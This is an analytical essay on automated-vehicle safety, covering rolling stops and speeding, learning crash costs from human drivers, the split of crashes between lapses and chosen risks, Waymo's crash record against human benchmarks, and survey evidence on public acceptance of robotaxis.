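Many drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping, and for a while Tesla's software did the same. In January 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars running a test version of Full Self-Driving. According to its recall report, the cars could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour, but only if the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. Tesla knew of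 no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, which it disabled with a software update.

The case for allowing rolling stops is that people make them constantly, drivers behind expect them, and a careful one at an empty junction seems harmless. Cost-benefit analysis could support them too. If a rolling stop saves two seconds and a crash is counted as a loss of 15 million seconds, the benefit exceeds the harm as long as the practice adds less than about one crash in 7.5 million stops.

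But nobody could check a probability that small by watching drivers. Tesla's conditions also depended on the software noticing everyone nearby. A full stop is most useful when the software has missed someone, such as a child, because the extra seconds give it another chance to see the child and give the child a chance to get out of the way. Human drivers who roll through take a similar risk, but they do so separately, whereas a program running in tens of thousands of cars has the same blind spot at every junction.

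Koopman and Widen think manufacturers who find a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it rather than ignore it. This can work, as in Idaho, which has let cyclists treat stop signs as give-way signs since 1982. People who want to give software more latitude can answer that laws change slowly and that lawmakers wrote some of them expecting drivers to bend them.

Regulations can also include exceptions. Regulation 157 lets a car cross partly into the next lane to get around an obstacle if this doesn't add to the risk. It also lets the car leave its lane to make way for an ambulance where national rules require it or where other drivers commonly do so, which is the one situation in which UNECE has the car copy people.

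### Driving at the speed of traffic

Speeding is a harder case than rolling through stop signs, because a car that obeys the limit can get in other people's way for miles. In 1964 the American researcher David Solomon reported that cars going much slower than average on rural highways crashed more often per mile than cars near the average speed. If that is right, a car that keeps to 55 while everyone else does 65 could add to the danger. Critics pointed out that many of the slow cars were slowing to turn or had just joined the road, which would explain some of their crashes. One respondent to the British call for evidence also feared that very cautious automated vehicles would provoke aggressive driving from people around them.

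Speed does the most harm to people outside the car. A car at 40 miles an hour has 78% more kinetic energy than the same car at 30, and a pedestrian it hits doesn't benefit from the faster trip. Prevailing speeds also arise partly because drivers copy one another. On a road with one lane each way, a car driving at the limit sets the pace for everyone behind it, so a large fleet of automated cars that kept to the limit could slow traffic instead of having to match it.

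Tesla's Standard profile goes with the flow of traffic, whereas the British draft would require vehicles to obey speed limits. The Act is slightly more lenient than the draft, since it requires an acceptably low risk of infractions rather than none. That wording can excuse a car that misses a temporary speed sign behind a parked lorry, but it is much harder to apply to a planner whose cost function makes speeding the best choice whenever neighbouring cars are speeding.

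## What human crash risk is made of

A planner that copies the prevailing speed copies one source of human crashes. Whether it also copies the others depends on why people crash. A driver turning left across traffic can go wrong in three ways. The driver may knowingly take a tight gap to save time, which is a chosen risk. The driver may believe the gap is safer than it is, which is a misjudged risk. Or the driver may be drunk, half asleep or reading a message, which is a lapse in attention or fitness to drive.

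A planner that learns from people doesn't drink or fall asleep, so the common objection that it will inherit their crash rate holds only if such lapses cause few crashes.

### What drivers choose when they speed up

Of the risks drivers choose, speed is the easiest to study, because they set it deliberately and can read it on the speedometer. In 1987 the US government let states raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph. *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) estimates that value from this change. The Department of Transportation's official figure is $13.2 million.

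Where states raised the limit, speeds rose by about 2.5 mph, or 4%, and fatality rates by roughly 35%. At those speeds, an extra 2.5 mph saves about two seconds per mile. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average hourly wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, or about $2.9 million in 2023 prices, with a sampling error of about a third. A state that accepted this exchange must have valued the hours more than the life, so the figure is an upper bound on the value it placed on a life. In a working-paper version, Ashenfelter and Greenstone also modelled the states' decisions, and the resulting values were generally smaller but very imprecise.

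The estimate is based on a choice by state governments, which set the limits. Drivers then used only about a quarter of the extra 10 mph. The estimate assumes that officials foresaw the deaths and weighed them on the public's behalf, and that an hour on the road is worth an hour's wages. Economists often value leisure travel at about half the wage, which would halve the estimate.

In 2015, the economist Arthur van Benthem examined the speed limit increases of 1987 and 1996 in the western United States. Raising the limit by 10 mph increased fatal accidents by 34 to 60%. For drivers themselves, going faster was worthwhile if they valued a statistical life at $6 million or less. Once van Benthem counted pollution and harm to other people, the higher limit was justified only if that value was below $0.9 million. Drivers can therefore choose a speed that is sensible for themselves but much too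 fast for society as a whole.

The 125,000 hours per death equal 450 million seconds. Dividing by the 158 police-reported crashes for each road death gives a crash weight of about 2.8 million seconds. The break-even weight at the left turn was 11 million, so a planner using this weight would take the five-second gap, while one using the official value's 15 million would not.

A planner that learns from drivers takes on almost all of the risk that comes from their speed, because a faster car needs more distance to stop and hits harder, however quickly its software reacts.

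### When the driver misjudges the gap

Suppose a driver is only just willing to accept an extra one-in-a-million chance of a crash to save two seconds. If the driver knew the odds, the crash weight is

$$W = \frac{2}{10^{-6}} = 2{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 23 \text{ days}$$

The recording would be the same if the driver had believed the chance was one in four million, but the choice would then imply a weight of 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

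Engineers who fit costs to demonstrations normally use the odds they calculate rather than the odds the driver had in mind, so they would arrive at 23 days. Their planner would then accept a one-in-a-million chance whenever it saved two seconds. If the driver had known the true odds, they would have refused anything worse than one in four million to save the same two seconds. The learned cost preserves the driver's mistake. Better sensors don't correct it, because the planner would still give too little weight to a risk it had measured correctly.

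Overconfidence makes drivers look less worried about crashing than they are. The typical American in Shariff and colleagues' survey claimed to be about three times as safe as the average driver. Someone who judged every gap with that much confidence would look, in a recording, a third as worried about crashing as they are. A nervous driver who overestimates the danger of a merge, by contrast, would teach the planner to hang back unnecessarily.

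An engineer who knew the odds the driver believed could correct for the driver's error by learning the weight from those odds and then applying it to the true odds, but finding out what the driver believed is difficult.

### Why watching more drivers doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate what people value from the errors they make. They describe a person as a pair, consisting of a reward function $R$ and a decision procedure $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi$, where

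$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a decision procedure that produces $\pi$ when given $R$, such as one that ignores $R$ and always outputs $\pi$.

In the left-turn example, this allows some strange explanations of why a driver takes the five-second gap. The driver may want nothing and take such gaps out of habit. Or the driver may want to crash but always make decisions that reduce the chance of crashing. The second explanation works because reversing both the sign of the reward and the decision procedure leaves the behaviour unchanged.

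Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest account that fits, as a scientist normally would, doesn't rule out such accounts either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Once a program describes the behaviour, adding "and does this regardless of what they want" takes hardly any extra code, so the absurd accounts are among the shortest. A realistic account takes more code because it has to list human biases and how strong each one is. The account in which the driver wants to crash is the realistic account with the signs reversed, so it is about as simple.

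More recordings wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Guessing wrong can also do great harm. However the observer acts on the guess, some reward function fits the behaviour and makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

The claim that realistic accounts need longer programs is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples, and the results about simplicity hold only for programming languages without odd built-in shortcuts. The proof that any reward function can fit any behaviour doesn't depend on the conjecture or the choice of programming language.

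For driving, most of the absurd accounts are harmless, because engineers already believe that drivers don't want to crash. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and they accept that people routinely and successfully use them to understand one another. Common sense rules out a driver who wants to crash, but it gives no reason to prefer 23 days over 93. Both figures fit ordinary drivers, and the planner behaves differently depending on which one the engineers pick.

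### Models of a driver who misjudges

Researchers can include people's possible errors in the model. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences and biases together. The computer calculates how likely the observed behaviour would be under each of many combinations of preference and bias, then raises the probability of the combinations that predict it best. The biases they modelled involved planning and time, such as looking only a few steps ahead, but the same approach could cover misjudged risk.

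Suppose the driver above accepts at most a one-in-four-million chance of a crash to save two seconds when crossing slow traffic, but a one-in-a-million chance when crossing fast traffic. The driver may judge both risks correctly and consider a crash as bad as losing 93 days in slow traffic, but only 23 days in fast traffic. Or the driver may consider a crash as bad as losing 93 days in both, and underestimate the danger of fast cars by a factor of four. The recordings fit both explanations equally well. The second is much more believable, but only because we assume that people mind fast crashes, which are worse, at least as much as slow ones.

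The best-known model of how people distort odds is cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. It replaces each probability $p$ with a decision weight:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

For losses, they estimated $\gamma$ at 0.69. The formula inflates small chances, so a one-in-a-million chance is weighted as if it were about one in 14,000. In 2020 Kwon and colleagues used this model in robots, including a simulated car, and it predicted people's risky choices better than the usual assumption that people are rational apart from random slips.

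| What the engineers assume about the driver's odds | Crash weight implied by the same choice |
|---|---|
| The driver inflated them, as in prospect theory | 7.7 hours |
| The driver knew them | 23 days |
| The driver thought them four times smaller | 93 days |

The top row probably gives the bias in the wrong direction for driving. Tversky and Kahneman's volunteers read the odds on a screen, and none of those odds were below 1%. In experiments published by Hertwig and colleagues in 2004, people who learned the odds by trying the options tended to underweight rare events, because most had rarely or never encountered one. Drivers learn about crashes in much the same way. So a developer who adopted a respected model of biased choice could set the planner's crash weight far too low.

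Many driver models don't try to separate belief from value. *Hierarchical Learned Risk-Aware Planning Framework for Human Driving Modeling* (Ludlow, Lyu and Dolan, 2024) calculates a risk score around each car from the positions and speeds of its neighbours, using over 80 hours of driving by about 4,500 cars on two Californian motorways. Drivers in the slowest lane had an average score of about 0.40 at that lane's typical speed, and those in the next lane about 0.49. The model treats such differences as preferences between lanes, but they could equally mean that drivers in the second lane didn't notice how close the other cars were. Which explanation is right matters little for simulating realistic traffic, the model's purpose, but it would matter a lot to anyone who used the scores as a target.

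Measuring drivers' beliefs directly would help more than better formulas. Researchers could show drivers clips of approaching cars, ask when each car would arrive, and compare the answers with the actual arrival times. They would still have to assume that the estimates drivers give in a laboratory are the ones they act on at a junction.

### How many crashes come from lapses

The best evidence on lapses comes from naturalistic driving studies, which use cameras and sensors to record volunteers driving their own cars for months. In 2016 Dingus and colleagues at Virginia Tech analysed 905 crashes from the largest such study, which is also the source of Goodall's figures on careful driving. Almost 90% of the crashes involved error, impairment, fatigue or distraction, and 68% involved a visible distraction such as a phone.

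Drivers were distracted in 68% of the crashes, but attentive driving would have prevented only about a third of them. The cameras also caught drivers doing something distracting during about 52% of ordinary driving, and their crash risk at those times was about double what it was when they were attentive. If an always-attentive population would have 100 crashes, the real one has 48 while drivers are attentive and 104 while they are distracted. So 104 of the 152 crashes, or 68%, happen while drivers are distracted, but removing the distraction would prevent only 52.

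In 2020, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reached a similar number by a different method. From investigators' files on more than 5,000 crashes, they attributed 23% to drivers who failed to see a hazard in time and 10% to drivers who were drunk, drugged, asleep or ill. They concluded that automated cars that drove too much like people might prevent only about a third of crashes. Decisions such as speeding and illegal manoeuvres contributed to about 40%, and a car that copied those decisions would keep having those crashes.

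Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group that includes self-driving companies, replied that, based on the same data, automated vehicles could avoid 72% of crashes if developers programmed them not to speed or break traffic laws. The difference between a third and 72% comes mostly from whether the cars take the risks that people choose to take.

Goodall estimates that careful driving has a crash rate about a third below average, which fits the lower figure. However, lapses probably account for a larger share of deaths.

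Software can learn to follow more closely than drivers intend, because the driving it learns from includes their lapses of attention. Huang and colleagues measure closeness as $e^{-h^2}$ for a gap of $h$ seconds. If drivers usually keep a two-second gap but let it shrink to half a second 5% of the time, when their minds wander, their average closeness is about 0.056, compared with 0.018 for a steady two seconds. A planner that reproduced this average with a steady gap would follow at 1.7 seconds. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning treats mistakes as random noise around what the driver prefers, but lapses nearly always bring cars closer together, so they don't cancel out. Developers can avoid most of this bias by discarding clips in which the driver looked away, if a camera recorded the driver's face.

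### An attentive driver in reconstructed crashes

Waymo has asked more directly how many fatal crashes a driver with no lapses would have avoided. Its reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), is a computer model of how quickly an attentive person brakes or swerves once a hazard appears.

In a 2022 study, Waymo's researchers simulated a small set of real fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, replacing the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with the model of an attentive driver. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's own software avoided 75% and cut the risk by 93%. If the simulations are right, attention explains most of the difference between the drivers who crashed and the software, and the software's faster reactions explain much less.

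This overstates how much attention would help in general. In every case a real driver had failed to avoid a death, so the set leaves out all the times that ordinary drivers avoided one. The company also ran the simulations of its own product.

An earlier Waymo study of the same crashes simulated the software driving the car that initiated the crash, and it avoided the crash in all 52 simulations. It did so mainly by not running the red light or not speeding, so the result reflects risks drivers chose at least as much as their lapses. When the software had to respond to another vehicle, it avoided 82% of 39 crashes. In the three crashes it could neither avoid nor make less severe, another vehicle hit it from behind.

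Comparing a car with a reference driver like this tests how well the car reacts, but not whether it was going too fast beforehand. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that by its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Because the model starts at the car's speed, the comparison doesn't show whether 17 mph was too fast beside a school at drop-off time.

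Waymo doesn't publish a crash rate for NIEON. To calculate one, it would need to know how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road, and nobody records that.

### The record of driverless fleets

Automated vehicles' crash records show what happens when a car without lapses drives among people. Waymo has by far the longest record and is the only large operator that publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

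*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024 with some 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas and years. It excluded freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not then use. Operators have had to report even tiny scrapes to the government, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes involving all companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that a reasonable person would or might have done so in 159 of them, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

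Waymo's own figures cover more miles and count crashes in which anyone reported an injury.

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 271 million, to June 2026 |
| Crashes counted | Those a reasonable person would report | Those with any reported injury |
| Waymo, per million miles | 1.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers, per million miles | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Safety multiple | 3.2 | 5.6 |

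The human rates look high compared with the national figure of 1.9 crashes per million miles partly because they count each vehicle in a crash. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer than for human drivers, close to the 82% Waymo reports. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed work, most recently *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues.

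The reductions vary widely by crash type. These are Waymo's injury crash counts to June 2026, next to the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 |
| Sideswipes and similar | 68 | 12 |

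Single-vehicle crashes usually happen because the driver was going too fast or not paying attention, and Waymo has nearly eliminated them. It has reduced rear-end crashes much less, mostly because other drivers cause them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos hit the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did but were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the 40% difference could be due to chance.

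Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found the same pattern across all the operators that report to the government. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Jang compared the mix of crashes rather than the crash rate, so the analysis didn't need mileage data. Crashes between a turning car and oncoming traffic, as in a left turn, made up a quarter to half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. This may mean that driverless cars wait for larger gaps, or only that their routes include fewer such turns. The finding is less certain than the one about rear-end crashes because a language model sorted written descriptions into crash types, and one of Jang's checks couldn't rule out sorting errors as the explanation.

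The human crash rate is the weakest part of these comparisons. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and the surrounding area and counted only police-recorded crashes. Waymo added an allowance for unreported injury crashes and gave more weight to the busy parts of the city where its cars drive most. Each choice is defensible, and the two studies cover different years, but their estimates differ by a factor of five, which is as large as the safety improvement over human drivers that people say they want.

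Empty cars also lower the injury figures. According to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger, and nobody inside an empty car can get hurt. In Jang's data, 44% of the more serious crashes of occupied automated cars injured someone, compared with 28% when empty cars are included. If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion, it would go from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, and the reduction would shrink from 82% to about 72%. This rough correction suggests that the advantage is real but somewhat smaller than the headline figure.

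Older human-driven cars often lack automatic braking and other aids, so including them in the comparison could also make Waymo look safer. Insurance claims suggest that this effect is small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people in the newest cars. These are liability claims, so they mostly leave out crashes that were someone else's fault.

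None of this evidence tests a car that never has lapses but otherwise drives like a person. Waymo developed its software to drive more cautiously than people in many situations, so its record reflects both constant attention and different driving choices, and no published figure separates their benefits. The record does show that a real vehicle can reach a multiple between three and six in city traffic, with no help from other drivers.

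### How far attention alone gets a car

Suppose that 70 of every 100 human crashes come from lapses. A car that never lapsed but otherwise kept human habits would have the other 30, which makes it 3.3 times safer. To be five times safer it could have only 20, so it would need to cut the 30 by a third. In general, if $L$ is the share of crashes that lapses cause and $c$ is the cut in the rest, the multiple is

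$$k = \frac{1}{(1-L)(1-c)}$$

| Share of crashes from lapses | Multiple from attention alone | Cut in other crashes to reach five |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 | 70% |
| Half | 2 | 60% |
| 70% | 3.3 | 33% |
| 80% | 5 | none |

In the invented left-turn example, waiting ten seconds for a clear road cuts the chance of a crash by 90% compared with taking the five-second gap. If those odds describe an attentive driver, a car that waited in 37 of every 100 turns and took the gap in the rest would cut its crashes on that turn by a third and add an average of 3.7 seconds per turn. To cut them by 70%, it would have to wait in 78 of every 100 turns, adding an average of 7.8 seconds.

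So driving like people and being five times safer are partly compatible, because some of the extra safety adds no travel time. How compatible they are depends on the share of crashes caused by lapses. If lapses cause 70% of crashes, the car could reach that target while driving almost like an ordinary careful person. If they cause one third, as most of the evidence on lapses in the strict sense suggests, a planner that copied human choices would fall far short of being five times safer, and most of the remaining improvement would have to come from changing those choices.

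The calculation also overstates the car's advantage, because it assumes the car removes every lapse, including other drivers'. Suppose 70 of 100 crashes between two human drivers began with a lapse by one of them, and lapse-free software replaced one driver in each pair. In about half of the 70, the lapse was the other driver's, so only 35 crashes would disappear. With 65 remaining, the multiple would be 1.5 instead of 3.3. An attentive car can avoid some of the crashes that other drivers' mistakes would cause. If it avoided 60% of them, roughly the share that Waymo's reference driver avoided in the fatal reconstructions, 44 crashes would remain and the multiple would be 2.3.

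Much of a Waymo's crash risk comes from other drivers. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main cause of only 10 of its 64 crashes. The other 54 come to about 1.1 per million miles, so a Waymo that never caused a crash, but was no better at avoiding other people's, would still be only 3.8 times safer than human drivers on this measure. To improve further, the car has to be harder to hit, for example by braking earlier and more gently or by leaving room for the driver behind to react. Recordings of human driving may not be the best source for learning this driving style.

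Software also makes mistakes that people don't. If a lapse-free car had five new crashes for every 100 human ones, it would need to halve the 30 instead of cutting them by a third. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, shows that the number can be larger. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, up to August 2023, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than human Uber drivers and Cruise's crashed more often, though each company had driven only about a million miles or less. In October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged the person along the road, which an attentive human driver would have been very unlikely to do. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road soon afterwards.

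Crash counts also don't show how severe the crashes are. A car that kept human speeds would crash less often than people do, but its crashes would be no less severe. On the rural interstates that Ashenfelter and Greenstone studied, a 2.5 mph rise in speed went with 35% more deaths. If a lapse-free car at the old speed were 3.3 times safer than human drivers, measured by deaths, then driving at the new speed would make it only about 2.5 times safer than those drivers were at the old speed.

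## Whether stated demands predict acceptance

A car that never lost attention but otherwise kept human habits would probably be one and a half to three times as safe as human drivers, less than the four to five times that people in China and South Korea asked for. If the public will reject any car that misses that figure, developers have to make the planner more cautious than people are, even if it then drives differently from the people in their recordings. Developers have more freedom if people would accept a less safe car than they ask for.

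### Human driving fails the same test

Liu, Wang and Vincent also asked respondents how much risk they would accept from human drivers. They compared the risk that half of each group accepted with the actual death rate, which people already tolerate.

| Deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual road deaths | 85 | 188 |
| Accepted from human-driven vehicles | 10 | 2.1 |
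| Accepted from self-driving vehicles | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual deaths divided by the number accepted from human drivers | 8.5 | 90 |

By these answers, human driving would have to become eight times safer in South Korea and 90 times safer in China before half the public found it acceptable. Yet people in both countries still use the roads every day. The Chinese respondents accepted about a fifth of the risk that the South Koreans did, though road deaths per head are more than twice as high in China. There is no sign that people in China resist cars far more than South Koreans do, as they would if these answers were thresholds for acceptance.

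Americans gave similar answers before self-driving cars were on the market. According to Liu and colleagues, respondents in the 1978 survey by Fischhoff's group and its 2013 repeat by Fox-Glassman and Weber wanted motor vehicles to be five to eight times safer. Between the two surveys, American road deaths fell by about two thirds per mile driven and by more than half per person. If the 1978 answers had described a fixed level of acceptable risk, that improvement should have cut the demand to roughly two or three times safer, but the demand hardly changed. The two groups were small and differed a lot, so this is only suggestive, but people seem to want driving to be several times safer than it currently is, regardless of how much safer it has already become.

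The other items on Fox-Glassman and Weber's list make the multiples look even less like thresholds for acceptance. The same participants wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer and police work 12 to 15 times safer, but nuclear power only about 2.6 times safer. Yet Americans have blocked nuclear plants, while hardly anyone campaigns to close ski slopes. Participants also rated handguns the riskiest of all 30 items but judged the present level of risk from handguns to be about right.

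A group can also be divided in ways that its average multiple doesn't show. Fox-Glassman and Weber counted anyone who found an activity "presently acceptable" as a multiple of one, and then took the geometric mean. If half the group had been content with cars and the other half had written "62 times safer", the mean would have been 7.9, the same as the actual mean for participants who rated risks first. A car eight times safer would then have satisfied only the half who were already content.

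### Tolerating an old risk and refusing a new one

Liu and colleagues think people put up with the danger of ordinary cars because they need them, so they don't conclude from the gap that the answers mean nothing. Nobody yet depends on a driverless car. Someone who turns down a robotaxi can take a taxi with a driver instead, and a city that keeps robotaxis out doesn't strand its commuters. On this reading, the demand for extra safety has no effect on ordinary driving, but it could determine whether people accept a new technology.

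Nuclear power partly fits this account. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated it the least voluntary of 30 items and the most dreaded, at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 2.6 for motor vehicles. People have vetoed nuclear power and they dread it, but the safety multiple they demanded of it was modest. The South Koreans who imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe as a human driver were still more afraid of it than of the human driver.

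If that is right, the multiple fails as a threshold, because people live with human driving, which falls far short of it, and might still refuse a machine that met it. Liu and colleagues also call acceptable risk a political matter, and write that their scheme of tolerable and acceptable levels is "not intended for immediate regulatory application".

### Tiny numbers and long lists

Stated demands predict behaviour badly partly because people rarely meet the risk in the form the question gives it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, tried to explain why so many motorists then didn't wear seat belts. They argued that people don't bother to protect themselves against very unlikely harms, and that the chance of injury on any single trip is too low to worry about.

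At the 2024 American death rate, there is about one death per 8.4 million ten-mile trips. A car five times as safe would reduce that to one per 42 million, but nobody choosing a ride on a phone can feel the difference. Over 50 years of driving 10,000 miles a year, the same two rates give a risk of death of about 1 in 170 and 1 in 840, which most people would care about. Surveys that ask about deaths per year in a whole population are closer to this lifetime view, while a person booking a ride considers a single trip. Someone can therefore sincerely ask for five times the safety in a survey and then not think about it when booking a ride.

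The response scale also matters. Liu and colleagues showed everyone a list of death risks from one in 1,000 to one in 10 million. Each risk on such a list is a multiple of the next, so the middle is one in 100,000, which is also the risk from human driving that half the South Koreans accepted. This may be a coincidence, since the Chinese answer was nearly five times lower. But people with no figure in mind often choose one near the middle of the range they are offered, and giving a second group a list shifted towards smaller risks would show how much the list affected the answers.

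This problem affects the absolute levels more than the comparison between human and machine. Both groups saw the same list, so it can't explain why one group accepted less risk than the other.

### What Americans said in 2025 and 2026

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, and 43% chose "not at all" (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Another 16% said they would be somewhat comfortable, and only 7% extremely or very comfortable.

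Each summer since 2019, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity founded by the American motoring association, has asked roughly 2,000 people the same questions about automation. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* covers licensed drivers who said they understood the subject at least a little. Among these drivers, trust in fully self-driving vehicles fell over the period while the fleets grew, as did comfort with riding in a self-driving taxi, bus or private car. Trust in driver assistance, where the car steers and brakes but the human stays responsible, rose.

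The foundation's survey also included 316 drivers who answered at both the start and the end of the period. More than half of those who had first preferred a car that drives itself everywhere later chose less automation, and half of those who had first wanted no automation later chose some. These shifts prove little on their own, because people at either end of a scale can move in only one direction. Across all starting preferences, however, about 35% moved towards less automation and 23% towards more. The foundation warns that these drivers may not represent the country.

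The foundation's highest level of automation is a car that drives itself "anywhere at any time". No such car exists, and robotaxis work only within their service areas. Some of the fall may therefore reflect doubts about a promise that companies have repeatedly made and not kept, more than doubts about the cars now on the road.

A separate annual survey by the motoring association itself asks about fear. The Daily Upside's *Robotaxis break through rider resistance as operators vie for dominance* reports that the share who were afraid jumped to 73% after the deaths of March 2018 and was down to 61% by February 2025. By then 13% would trust a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier. The 2018 jump took years to fade, and fear only returned to about its earlier level.

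Some objections to driverless vehicles, such as the loss of taxi drivers' work, would remain however safe the vehicles were. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* describes an analysis by Behram Wali and colleagues at the University of California San Diego of answers from 4,631 members of Pew's panel. About 62% would probably or definitely not want to ride in a driverless vehicle. Around 85% expected such vehicles to cost jobs, and 46% expected them to widen the income gap, while 6% expected them to narrow it. Better-educated and richer people were more willing to ride and also more likely to expect these harms.

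### Whether riding changes minds

The widest gap in Pew's data is between people who have ridden in a driverless car and people who have not. Of the 5% of adults who have, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of the rest. The TBD National Center, a transport research group at the University of Texas, surveyed 8,567 people and found that past riders were about three times as likely as others to feel comfortable riding alone, and about three times as likely to feel comfortable walking or cycling near an automated vehicle.

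Pew's survey can't show how much riding changes people's minds. It found that 40% of riders were very comfortable, compared with 5% of non-riders. If riding changed nobody's mind, then about 7% of adults were very comfortable all along, and 30% of that group had taken a ride, compared with 3% of everybody else. That is easy to believe of a service that people have to seek out and book, so the whole gap could come from who chooses to ride. It could also come entirely from the rides, if riders started out like everyone else. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

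Comparing cities avoids part of the problem, because residents don't choose whether Waymo starts operating where they live. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports on a poll of more than 3,000 American consumers, published in January 2026.

| | Where Waymo operates | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis should be legal | 52% | 34% |
| Parents who would let a child under 18 ride in one | 30% | 12% |
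| Women more worried by the technology than by harassment or assault by a human driver | 56% | 69% |

Waymo chose the cities, though, and it started in places with mild weather, willing state governments and, in San Francisco's case, many technology workers. Their residents may already have been friendlier to robotaxis. Polling the same cities before and after the cars arrived would show how much attitudes changed. Even where robotaxis are common, 70% of parents would not put a child in one.

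Purchase records have the same weakness. YipitData, a firm that analyses email receipts, compared established Uber customers who first tried Waymo in the second half of 2025 with customers who never did, using data from the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Unlike the polls, it had data from before and after customers tried Waymo. But YipitData warns that the Waymo users had selected themselves and were unusually heavy users of ride-hailing, so it treats the results as associations only.

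The British trial in which belief in the safety of self-driving cars rose from 68.3% to 83.6% comes closer to the right design, because researchers surveyed participants before and after they rode. The rise is decent evidence that riding reassures people who are willing to take part. It is much weaker evidence about the 43% of Americans who would be not at all comfortable. To learn about them, researchers would have to offer free rides by lottery and compare everyone who was offered a ride, including those who refused, with everyone who was not.

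### What people do with their money

Paid rides grew quickly while polls remained negative. Waymo more than tripled its volume in 2025 to 15 million rides. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, and by late October it operated in 15 American cities, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. Hubbard counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a state record and 50% more than a year earlier.

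YipitData also estimated that robotaxis took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*. Waymo must have regular riders, since in June 2026 it began offering its most frequent ones a subscription at $29.99 a month, with priority matching and free cancellation (Popa (2026), in *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*).

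This is all consistent with the polls. The 7% of American adults who would be very comfortable in a driverless car are roughly 19 million people, so 15 million rides is less than one per person. A robotaxi company can grow for years by serving people who are willing to ride, while most Americans would rather not. Ridership can therefore show whether enough people accept the cars to keep a business going, but not whether the majority would tolerate them on every street.

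Fares offer a little more evidence of how riders see the risk. Obi, a company that compares ride-hailing prices, simulated more than 94,000 ride requests in the San Francisco Bay Area from late November 2025 to 1 January 2026. Traders Union's *Robotaxi vs Uber* compares the results with Obi's figures for April 2025.

| Average fare | April 2025 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
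| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |
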